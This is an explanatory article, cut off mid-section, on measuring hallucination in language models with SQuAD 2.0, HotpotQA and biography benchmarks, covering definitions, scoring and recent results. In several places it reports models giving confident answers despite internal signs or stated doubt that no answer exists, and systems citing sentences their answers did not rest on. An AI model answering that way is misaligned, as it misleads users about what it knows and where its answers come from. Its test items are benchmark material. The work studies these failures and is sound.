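# HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and biography generation as benchmarks for hallucination in language models

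## What a hallucination benchmark measures

A hallucination benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model makes things up. Researchers give the model a fixed set of prompts, check its responses against a trusted text or record, and report the percentage that fail. Three common tasks are answering questions from SQuAD 2.0, answering questions from HotpotQA (both datasets date from 2018), and writing short biographies of real people. The percentages from these tasks measure different things, largely because researchers defined "hallucination" differently.

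### Correctness and faithfulness

In its broadest current sense, a hallucination is fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the relevant evidence. Accounts of the word's origin differ. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) dates it to 2017 work on turning data into text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) starts with machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to its source sentence. In both cases, researchers could check the output against the input. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) still defined the term relative to a source, as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Because people often ask chatbots questions without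 supplying a source, the word spread to also cover false statements about the world.

The definition of hallucination is still not settled. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

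"Hallucination" can mean a failure of factual correctness or of faithfulness. An answer is factually correct if it matches the world, and faithful if a given text, such as a paragraph supplied with the question, supports it. An answer can have either property without the other.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's bid to become mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A system's summary placed it in 2016, which is correct but not supported by the article. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) includes a test item for the reverse case. The model gets a 31-line text with a planted line that makes Sydney the capital of Australia, and is told to answer using only the text. The answer "Sydney" is then faithful to the text but false,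 and the model can give the correct answer, "Canberra", only by departing from the text.

Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material that summarization systems added from outside the article was wrong, so unfaithfulness and factual error mostly occurred together. Those systems were much weaker than today's, and the ones pretrained on large amounts of text had the highest share of true additions. A model that knows more can more often add true information that isn't in the article, so this overlap is a poor guide to current models.

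Researchers also sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same article mentions clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccines, and the summary adds that China has started some, which may well be true.

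"Extrinsic" has since gained a second meaning. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to output that contradicts either the training data or external reality. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says, after the 2024 Paris games, that the latest Summer Olympics were held in Tokyo in 2021. *HalluLens* does not count this as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data, but anyone checking it against an up-to-date encyclopedia would mark it wrong. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, so *HalluLens* builds its tests from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. Wikipedia therefore serves as a proxy for both the training data and external reality.

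### From a prompt to a rate

Whatever the definition, every benchmark of this sort runs through the same chain. A prompt goes to the model, with or without a source text, and the model responds. A person or a program then picks out the unit to judge, which is either the whole answer or a single claim, meaning a short statement with one piece of information in it. A labelling rule sorts the units into hallucinations and the rest. Finally a formula turns the labels into a number, in the simplest case:

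hallucination rate = (units labelled as hallucinations) ÷ (units judged)

The hallucination rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. Liu and colleagues count an output as hallucinated if at least one claim in it is false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, compute the share of claims that are supported. ChatGPT's biographies in their study averaged about 35 claims. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the hallucination rate for these biographies would be 5% counted by claim and about 83% (1 − 0.95³⁵) counted by answer.

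Labelling rules vary just as much, especially for claims that the evidence doesn't address. Liu and colleagues label such claims "unknown" and do not treat them as hallucinations. Min and colleagues' annotators had no such option. When one system credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, and neither Wikipedia page mentioned the other, the claim was labelled not supported. Norman and colleagues include "unverified" statements in their definition of hallucination, with a human expert as the judge. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* labels each of 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people as true or false.

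Designers also have to decide which source to judge an answer against when two sources disagree. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This is a good answer when judged against the real world, but a hallucination when judged against the passage.

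### The three tasks

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, in which a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question about it. Many of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, and the correct response to these is to decline to answer, which is called abstention. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but does not name it, and the question is what the treaty was called. The name of a different law, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, appears a few words later, and a system that responds with this name gives an answer the text does not support.

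HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) consists mainly of questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The article on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and an article on another album names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. The dataset stores that one word as the reference answer, which researchers compare with whatever a model writes.

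The biography task has no reference answer. Min and colleagues prompt the model with "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name, split the response into claims, and check each claim against English Wikipedia. Their measure, FActScore, is the share of a response's claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts the model answered.

All three benchmarks treat Wikipedia as the source of truth, whether as the text to read, the origin of the reference answers or the evidence for checking claims. Wikipedia is broad, free and fairly consistent, but it is not always right. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims labelled "not supported" and found that one came from Wikipedia itself. A table there listed a single award for the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala's *Kick*, while the running text credited him with several, and the system had repeated the running text. The annotators caught this case because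 Wikipedia contradicted itself, but where Wikipedia is consistently wrong, a model scores well by repeating the error.

SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, both from 2018, were originally designed to test reading systems, not to measure hallucination. With SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted to stop these systems from guessing when a text held no answer. With HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues wanted systems that could combine facts across documents. Most systems at the time answered by copying a stretch of words from the text they were given, so they could pick the wrong words but had little scope to invent an answer.

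Because language models write their answers freely, older question-answering datasets have found a new use in testing for hallucination. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write plausible false answers to HotpotQA questions, to test whether models can recognise hallucinations. In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) compared models on several tasks, including SQuAD 2.0. They classed it as a test of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful model should notice when a question is unanswerable and refuse to make up an answer.

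*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses 9,000 questions from HotpotQA and 10,570 from SQuAD. The SQuAD questions come from the 2016 version, which has no unanswerable questions, so it is worth checking which version of SQuAD a paper uses.

### With and without a text

A closed-book test gives the model a question but no source text, so the model must rely on what it learned in training. Kim and colleagues chose closed-book questions for their experiments because the model's stored knowledge is then the only possible source of the answer. A grounded test also provides a text, and the model must answer from it. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark collection, builds a grounded prompt from an instruction, a context and a question. One of its standard instructions is "Please answer the question based strictly on the provided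 context."

A pilot experiment in *From Architecture to Output* illustrates how much scores for correctness and faithfulness can differ. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, correctly answered 23 of 24 simple questions about capitals, currencies and chemical symbols closed-book. It was then asked each question three more times, each time after a nine-sentence text containing a false answer, and it gave the false answer in all 72 trials. Those responses score zero for correctness and 100% for faithfulness to the text. Mamba-1.4B, another small model, answered all 24 questions correctly closed-book and gave the false answer in only 17 of the 72 trials. Both models are tiny, and the texts were deliberately misleading. Correctness and faithfulness would coincide far more often with an accurate paragraph from Wikipedia.

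Hong and colleagues gave each model one average score for faithfulness tasks and another for factuality tasks, which included closed-book questions. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B scored higher than the base model on faithfulness (43.3 against 38.6) but lower on factuality (50.7 against 55.4). The size of these gaps means little because each average combines different tasks and metrics. Their direction is more informative, since a single "hallucination score" would have hidden that the model improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

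HotpotQA can be used as a grounded or a closed-book test. Yang and colleagues designed two grounded versions, one that supplies ten paragraphs (two needed to answer the question and eight distractors) and one in which the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Researchers can also give a language model the question alone, and a wrong answer then points to missing or badly combined knowledge rather than to misreading a passage. *RAG-Stress* (2026) uses closed-book results in a grounded test. It reports accuracy over all the HotpotQA questions, along with a second percentage that covers only the questions each model had answered correctly closed-book. It does not subtract one figure from the other because their denominators differ.

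SQuAD 2.0 is harder to use closed-book, because its unanswerable questions are unanswerable only from the paragraph supplied with them. One example is the question of what a 1937 whaling treaty was called. The treaty did have a name, so a model that gave it from memory would be correct, but the dataset has no reference answer to compare it with. Biography generation is usually closed-book, but Min and colleagues also ran the same prompts on PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, so its score reflects search as well as memory.

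### Scores and configurations

In *Mycelium*, a meta-study from October 2026, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat hallucination as a property of an "evaluated configuration" (the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit of evaluation) rather than an intrinsic property of a model. They study hallucination detectors, which predict whether an output is a hallucination without seeing the reference answer, and their formula always scores a detector together with a benchmark. But their reasoning also applies to the hallucination rates of models, because a change at any step from the prompt to the formula can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

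A single line of instruction can change a measured hallucination rate. Kim and colleagues sorted the questions that two open models had answered wrongly, counting an error as a hallucination only if the model expressed no uncertainty. With prompts that asked only for an answer, 98% of these questions counted as hallucinations. When they added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 68%. Part of the drop comes from a lenient rule that excluded a question if the model expressed doubt under any one of the prompts and answered correctly under none.

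HotpotQA alone can be used to measure a model's closed-book error rate, its grounded error rate and, through HaluEval, how accurately it tells right answers from planted false ones. ChatGPT scored 62.6% on the HaluEval questions, but the remaining 37.4% is not its hallucination rate on HotpotQA, because the false answers were created for the test. According to Belikova and Rykov, scores can be compared directly only if the benchmarks are sufficiently alike in what they count as a hallucination, their unit and labels, their metric, and their mix of examples. SQuAD 2.0 and biography scores differ on all of these.

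## SQuAD 2.0 and questions the paragraph does not answer

About half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the supplied paragraph. A model that answers one of them anyway has hallucinated, in the sense that its answer is unfaithful to the text.

### Writing unanswerable questions

Every question in the 2016 version of SQuAD was answerable, so a system could do well by picking the words that looked most like an answer, without checking that the paragraph supported them. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues added 53,775 unanswerable questions, which they paid online crowdworkers to write about the same paragraphs.

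Each worker got a full Wikipedia article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph. A question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, which the worker then highlighted. For the question about the 1937 whaling treaty, the wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". Another question about the same paragraph is "Which laws faced significant opposition?" The text says only that some later laws met little opposition, and the wrong answer is "later laws".

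Without these two conditions, a system could reject some questions without reading closely, either because they shared few words with the paragraph or because they asked for, say, a company when the text named none. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried generating unanswerable questions automatically, either by pairing a question with the wrong paragraph from the same article or by changing names and numbers and replacing words with their opposites. The best system of the time scored 83.0 and 89.6 on data with these automatic questions, against 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, so the human-written unanswerable questions were much harder to spot.

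| Part of the dataset | Articles | Questions | Unanswerable | Share unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 442 | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33% |
| Development | 35 | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50% |
| Test | 28 | 8,862 | 4,332 | 49% |

The official test set is hidden, so researchers usually evaluate language models on the public development set. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen questions labeled unanswerable in the development set and sorted them by the reason the paragraph gives no answer.

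| Type | What the paragraph says | What the question asks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Several hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | Which pharmacy functions nobody has ever outsourced | 9% |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let the rainforest spread | Whose extinction made rainforests decline | 20% |
| Swapped name, number or date | A sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report | The projection in the fourth report | 21% |
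| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | What BSkyB gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle, then returned and held the city | After which battle they left for good | 4% |
| Other missing information | A 2011 study blamed the Black Death on the bacterium *Y. pestis* | Who discovered *Y. pestis* | 24% |
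| Answerable after all | The answer | Something the paragraph does answer | 7% |

The mislabelled questions in the last row are a problem for measuring hallucination with SQuAD 2.0, because the scoring counts a correct answer to one of them as an error. A perfect reader would therefore appear to hallucinate on about 7% of the unanswerable questions. Because the sample was only 100, the true share of bad labels could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

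### The headline score and the hallucination rate

On an answerable question, a system earns credit for agreeing with a reference answer, either by exact match (1 or 0) or by token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 1 and any other response earns 0 under both measures. The headline score is the average over all questions, which one can write as

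headline score = 100 × [u × A + (1 − u) × F]

where u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, A is the share of those on which the system abstains, and F is its average score on the answerable questions. The hallucination rate on the unanswerable questions is 1 − A.

In the test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so u is 0.489. A program that always abstains scores 48.9. A program that answers every answerable question perfectly but never abstains scores nearly the same, 51.1, even though it hallucinates on every unanswerable question.

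The same happens at higher scores. A system could reach 80 by abstaining on all the unanswerable questions and averaging 0.61 on the rest, or by getting every answerable question right and abstaining on only 59% of the unanswerable ones. An overall score of 80 is therefore compatible with any hallucination rate from 0 to 41%, and finding the actual rate requires scoring the unanswerable questions separately.

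In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three systems, the best of which had a token F1 of 66.3 on the test set, while the other two scored about 62. Each system estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when this passed a threshold. Humans scored 89.5, by majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Specialised systems later overtook the human score, and the highest official leaderboard result that *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) cites is 93.2.

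When the 2018 systems answered an unanswerable question, their answer exactly matched the planted one 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 46% for humans. Most of these errors therefore probably came from taking words from the paragraph that answer a different question. Language models can make the same mistake, but they can also answer from memory. A model asked who discovered *Y. pestis* might answer "Alexandre Yersin", which is true but isn't in the paragraph. SQuAD 2.0 scores that answer zero, as it does a false one.

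### Abstention depends on the prompt

The 2018 systems had abstention built in, whereas a language model has to write that it cannot answer. Whether it does so depends heavily on whether the prompt includes that option. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three open models the SQuAD 2.0 development questions with two kinds of prompt. One contained only a request for an answer, and the other also contained instructions for what to do if the question had none.

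They scored abstention with a different kind of F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. The models scored between 37 and 46 with the plain prompt and between 85 and 92 with the hint. However, the hint also made the models somewhat worse on answerable questions, where token F1 fell by 8.3% on average across the models and three datasets.

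Slobodkin and colleagues then looked for signs of answerability in the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took the last layer's numbers for the first token (word or piece of a word) of each response and trained a linear classifier on 800 examples to predict whether the question was answerable. Even with the plain prompt, the classifier scored 83 to 90 on SQuAD 2.0, about twice the scores of the models' own responses. A control classifier that used the models' first layer, before any processing of context, scored 39 to 48.

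A classifier can detect information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also erased the pattern the classifier relied on from one model, Flan-UL2. Its abstention F1 dropped from 50.1 to 31.2, which is good evidence that the model was using the information. These models often encoded that the paragraph had no answer but gave one anyway. A high hallucination rate under a prompt that doesn't mention abstention is therefore weak evidence of poor reading comprehension.

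### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some are about the future and some lack necessary details. SQuAD 2.0 is in the group called "underspecified context", in which more text would make the question answerable. One of its paragraphs describes University of Chicago events in January, May and summer, and the question is what happens there every February. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, correctly replied that the text mentions no February event.

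Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measure abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The hallucination rate on these questions is 1 minus the recall, provided the scorer can recognise an abstention. Abstentions can take many forms, so the researchers use a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge.

The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but it caught only 83% of the real abstentions. If it missed the same share on SQuAD 2.0, a model that abstained every time would get a recall of 0.83 and appear to hallucinate on 17% of the questions. The judge's prompt also included the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, which could have biased its judgments. A bigger judge would not have helped much, since GPT-4o reached 89% agreement and caught fewer abstentions.

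A smaller rerun, Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, gives Llama 3.1 8B a recall of 0.759 on SQuAD 2.0. The model also judged its own answers, and by that count it answered about 24% of the unanswerable questions. The rerun used at most 100 questions from each dataset, so the margin of error is at least eight points in either direction.

The best-known result from *AbstentionBench* concerns reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Abstention recall across all the datasets was 24 percentage points lower on average, falling from 0.66 to 0.46 for a Llama model and from 0.71 to 0.43 for a Qwen model, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. The reasoning models often gave definite answers after reasoning that contained expressions of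 doubt.

This finding is narrow because it comes from two open models trained by particular methods. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. Size also made little difference, as Llama 3.1 had a recall of 0.66 at 8 billion parameters and 0.68 at 405 billion. All of these models are now old.

### Results from 2026

Sekharan and colleagues ran more recent models on 10,000 questions from the development set, of which 5,010 were unanswerable. They prompted each model to return an empty answer if the paragraph did not support one, so abstentions were unambiguous. They also fine-tuned (further trained) three open models on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training examples.

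| Model | Exact match, all questions | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3 | 39.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 51.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 94.2 | 5.4% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 87.5 | 6.0% | – |
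| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 11.9% | – |

As the formula predicts, a model can have a higher exact-match score than another and still hallucinate more often. Gemini scores higher than Claude but answers more of the unanswerable questions. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scores almost six points higher than Claude and also hallucinates more often. Much of its advantage comes from learning to phrase answers the way the dataset does, which has little to do with hallucination.

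Claude's 8.5% and Gemini's 11.3% are close to the 7% of mislabelled questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in their sample. Sekharan and colleagues checked whether the answers to "unanswerable" questions were really hallucinations by giving another model, gpt-6-luna, the paragraph, the question and the answer, but not the dataset's label. It judged 385 of Claude's 426 answers and 517 of Gemini's 564 to be complete and supported by the text. If the judge was right every time, the real hallucination rates were under 1%.

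That is probably too generous. The judge accepted about 93% of all answers, including those to answerable questions, and the same planted distractors may have misled both it and the models. Sekharan and colleagues treat its verdicts as disagreements to investigate. Still, if 7% of the labels are wrong, even a flawless reader would have a rate close to Claude's. At this level, SQuAD 2.0 cannot reliably rank models by how much they hallucinate, at least until someone rechecks the labels by hand.

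SQuAD 2.0 can still measure differences between smaller models. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) presents a method for training a model on another model's feedback and tests it on the full development set. The trained Qwen3 and Llama models had correct-abstention rates of 71.6% and 73.0%, higher than those of their stronger teacher models. A rival method scored very poorly with Llama, apparently because the trained model began its reasoning with a malformed tag. A formatting error can therefore lower a SQuAD 2.0 score even when the model has read the paragraph correctly.

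Newer models can also fail to abstain when the test takes a different form. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) has models match questions to a shared pool of answers from which some of the correct ones are missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, but it still gave false answers to 17% of the questions with no correct option on the reading test QuALITY and 21% on RACE. The Qwen models answered at least 90% of such questions. These figures aren't comparable with those from SQuAD 2.0, because the passage may well contain the answer even though the option is missing. They do suggest that a model that abstains well on SQuAD 2.0 may not do so on other tests.

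### Longer documents

SQuAD paragraphs are short, but people often ask chatbots about long reports or whole folders of files. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran essentially the same test on much longer texts. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, and used templates to turn it into documents. Some questions asked about things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. A model that gives a specific answer to one of these questions has invented that answer.

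This design avoids two weaknesses of SQuAD 2.0. The database shows whether a question is answerable, so nobody has to judge, and a model cannot answer from memory about things that do not exist. But Roig's questions come from templates, and no one wrote them to fit a tempting wrong answer in the text.

Roig tested 35 open models on 32,000 tokens of documents, roughly 24,000 words. The best, GLM 4.5, made up answers to 1.2% of the questions that the documents did not answer. Other strong models did so for 5% to 7%, and the median was about 25%. These figures use each model's lowest rate under any setting, so ordinary use would probably produce more errors.

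Most models got worse as the text got longer, some much more than others. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B went from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 10.3% at 200,000, the lowest rate of the 11 models tested at that length. GLM 4.6 also started at 7.0% but reached 69.5%, a difference between the two models that a test on single paragraphs could not have shown.

Roig also found that a model's skill at finding facts is a poor predictor of how often it makes up answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but it made up answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. A SQuAD 2.0 headline score hides this same separation between F and A.

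### Questions written to mislead

The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions could see the paragraph and intended the questions to mislead. People who consult a document usually ask questions because they haven't read it, and they don't intend those questions to be unanswerable. Their unanswerable questions may be less misleading, but they may also match the text less closely.

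Unanswerable questions are less common when they arise naturally than they are in SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a summary of each news article. Of their questions, 9.5% had no answer in the full text. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8.5% of unanswerable questions. At that rate, these errors would affect 4.3% of all questions if half were unanswerable, but 0.8% if only 9.5% were. This assumes the model errs equally often on natural and adversarial questions, which it may not.

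Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on this point because it also used Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. They made a search unanswerable by pairing it with the most similar paragraph from the right article that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. With the plain prompt, the three models' abstention F1 was 6 to 22, compared with 37 to 46 on SQuAD 2.0. With the hint, it rose to about 85, which was level with the SQuAD 2.0 score for one model and six to eight points lower for the other two.

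So the natural questions were harder for these models, even though they weren't designed to deceive. Slobodkin and colleagues suggest this is because the models had trained mostly on datasets like SQuAD and less on searches, which often aren't phrased as questions. Mislabelling may also contribute. Kirichenko and colleagues considered this version of Natural Questions for *AbstentionBench* but left it out because many of the searches were answerable even without the paragraph.

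### Questions that nobody can answer

A different paragraph could answer the SQuAD 2.0 question about the name of the 1937 treaty, but other datasets contain questions that no text can answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) draws this contrast between SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, a 2023 dataset whose questions have no definitive answer and are given to models without any source text.

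To abstain on SQuAD 2.0, a model has to compare the question with the text and notice that the answer is missing, whereas on SelfAware it has no text to check and has to recognise a kind of question that nobody can answer. In the Inspect Evals rerun, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.759 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.607 on SelfAware. It reached 0.913 on Known Unknowns, another set of questions about things like future events and unsolved problems. The samples are small, but the difference between SelfAware and Known Unknowns is large enough to show that even broadly similar questions can give very different results.

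### SQuAD without its paragraphs

Some researchers use SQuAD questions without the paragraphs, which tests recall from training instead of faithfulness to a given text. The unanswerable questions have no reference answers, so only the answerable ones are of much use in this closed-book setting.

Even these can become ambiguous without the paragraph, because they were written for people who had just read it. One question is "What does the report from the United Nations Development Programme show?" The reference answer is a framework, in chart form, for applying the concept of decentralization. The programme has published many reports, so a model given only the question cannot identify the right one. A sensible request for clarification scores zero, as does an accurate description of a different report, which may also be counted as a hallucination.

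## HotpotQA and questions that need two documents

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can detect that a passage doesn't contain the answer. Nearly every HotpotQA question has an answer, but the facts behind it are spread over two Wikipedia articles. A hallucination on HotpotQA is therefore usually a wrong answer, and it is hard to draw conclusions about the model from either a wrong answer or a right one.

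### Building the questions

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues found that crowdworkers struggled to write a sensible two-article question about an arbitrary set of paragraphs, so they looked for paragraphs that were already connected. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from October 1, 2017 and collected every hyperlink in the first paragraph of each article. These links formed a directed graph, in which article A points to article B if A's first paragraph links to B.

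If article A links to article B, a question can require the reader to identify B's subject from A and then find a fact about it in B. One example is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader first has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke, and then look up his date of birth. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity. Some links lead to poor questions. Many articles link to a country they have little in common with, and few crowdworkers can write a good question about the IPv4 protocol, so the researchers allowed only bridge entities from categories they had checked by hand.

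About three quarters of the sampled pairs came from this graph. The rest came from 42 lists of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains, and workers wrote questions comparing two entries. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. A reader has to look up both bands to answer that, but needs only the article on Iron Maiden to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?"

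Workers also marked the sentences a reader needs to answer the question, which the dataset calls supporting facts. The two paragraphs for the Malfunkshun question contain eight sentences in total, and the worker marked five. Two, from the paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus*, say that the album is by Malfunkshun and that the band's singer, Andrew Wood, had died. The other three, from the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, introduce that band, name Wood as its frontman and say that he died days before "Apple" was due out.

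Yang and colleagues reserved only some of their 112,779 questions for testing. They put 18,089 in the training set because the workers who wrote them tended to produce questions that needed only one paragraph. They then trained a question-answering system on the rest and added the 60% that it answered correctly with high confidence to the training set. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, come from the remaining questions. Error rates on HotpotQA are therefore measured on questions that a 2018 system did not answer correctly with high confidence, and would probably be lower across all the questions the workers wrote.

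### Ten paragraphs, all of Wikipedia, or nothing

Yang and colleagues call the ten-paragraph version of the test the distractor setting. It shuffles the two needed paragraphs with eight distractors, which a search program picked because their wording resembles the question. In the other version, the full-wiki setting, the system has to search more than five million opening paragraphs.

Hallucination research often uses the questions closed-book instead, and work on search also uses the closed-book setting as a baseline. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines document search with an automatically built graph of facts, and compares it with giving models only the question. The comparison uses 500 HotpotQA questions and four models, the most capable of which is GPT-4o. With 500 questions, a score has a margin of error of up to about four points either way,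 so small differences between methods mean little.

### Checking the evidence as well as the answer

In the original design, a system gives an answer and cites the sentences that support it. Yang and colleagues score the two together, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the expected output that the system gave. Both measures count words for the answer and sentences for the evidence.

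joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and cites four sentences, two of which are among the five that the worker marked. The answer has a precision and recall of 1. The evidence has a precision of 2/4 = 0.5 and a recall of 2/5 = 0.4. Joint F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. The system would score 1 on the answer alone. A right answer with no correct evidence gets a joint F1 of 0, and so does a completely wrong answer with perfect evidence.

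This only loosely checks whether the answer rests on the right text. Only one of the eight sentences contains the name Malfunkshun. The system could cite four sentences about Mother Love Bone, two marked and two unmarked, and still get 0.44 without citing any that mention its answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, found that real systems do this. In one system from 2019, 11.6% of the answers were outside the sentences it cited. When they deleted up to four of the cited sentences and ran the system again, its answer stayed the same 23% of the time. Some of those answers may have had support elsewhere in the ten paragraphs, but in other cases the system probably didn't rely on the sentences it cited.

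Most hallucination studies grade only the answer, not the evidence cited for it, because a closed-book model has no sentences to cite and an ordinary chatbot doesn't cite numbered sentences unless the prompt tells it to. The score is therefore a weak measure of faithfulness. A model that ignores the supplied paragraphs and recalls "Malfunkshun" from training gets the same credit as one that worked it out from the text.

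### What a wrong answer can mean

On the test set, Yang and colleagues' own system had an answer F1 of 59.0 and a joint F1 of 41.4 in the distractor setting, and 34.4 and 17.9 in the full-wiki setting. The human scores they report, 91.4 and 82.6, are for the people who wrote the questions. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) gave new readers 125 HotpotQA questions, each with its ten paragraphs, and the readers' majority answers had an F1 of 84.5. By then a standard system scored 78.4, so the gap between systems and people had nearly closed.

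The drop from 59.0 to 34.4 comes mostly from search. Comparison questions usually name both things being compared, so the articles are easy to find, and on the development set their F1 fell only from 55.1 to 50.7. F1 on bridge questions, which don't name the entity connecting the two articles, fell from 59.1 to 30.4. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) give the example of a question that asks for the former name of the animal protected by a nature reserve. The animal is the bonobo, but the word isn't in the question, and their search failed to find the paragraph about bonobos. Their system had an F1 of 39.1 with 500 retrieved paragraphs and 53.1 when they added the two paragraphs needed to answer each question, so at least 14 points of its shortfall came from search.

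A model can also fail in the closed-book setting, where it cannot search, for example by answering the Malfunkshun question with "Pearl Jam". It may never have learned that Wood sang in Malfunkshun. Or it may know that, and also know that he died just before "Apple" came out, but fail to connect the two facts. A model with a search tool might give the same wrong answer because it didn't find the right page. All three failures add the same amount to the hallucination rate, but they need different remedies.

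Even a model that connects facts perfectly will do worse on HotpotQA than on simpler questions. Trivedi and colleagues point out that if a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets a question with k steps right with probability at most pᵏ. A model that is wrong about 10% of single facts would therefore get at most 81% of two-step questions and 66% of four-step questions right. To show that linking facts is itself a weakness, a researcher would have to ask about each fact separately and find that the model does worse on the combined question than those results predict.

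### Right answers by a shortcut

A right answer is also ambiguous, because many HotpotQA questions don't require both paragraphs. Three studies from 2019 showed this in different ways.

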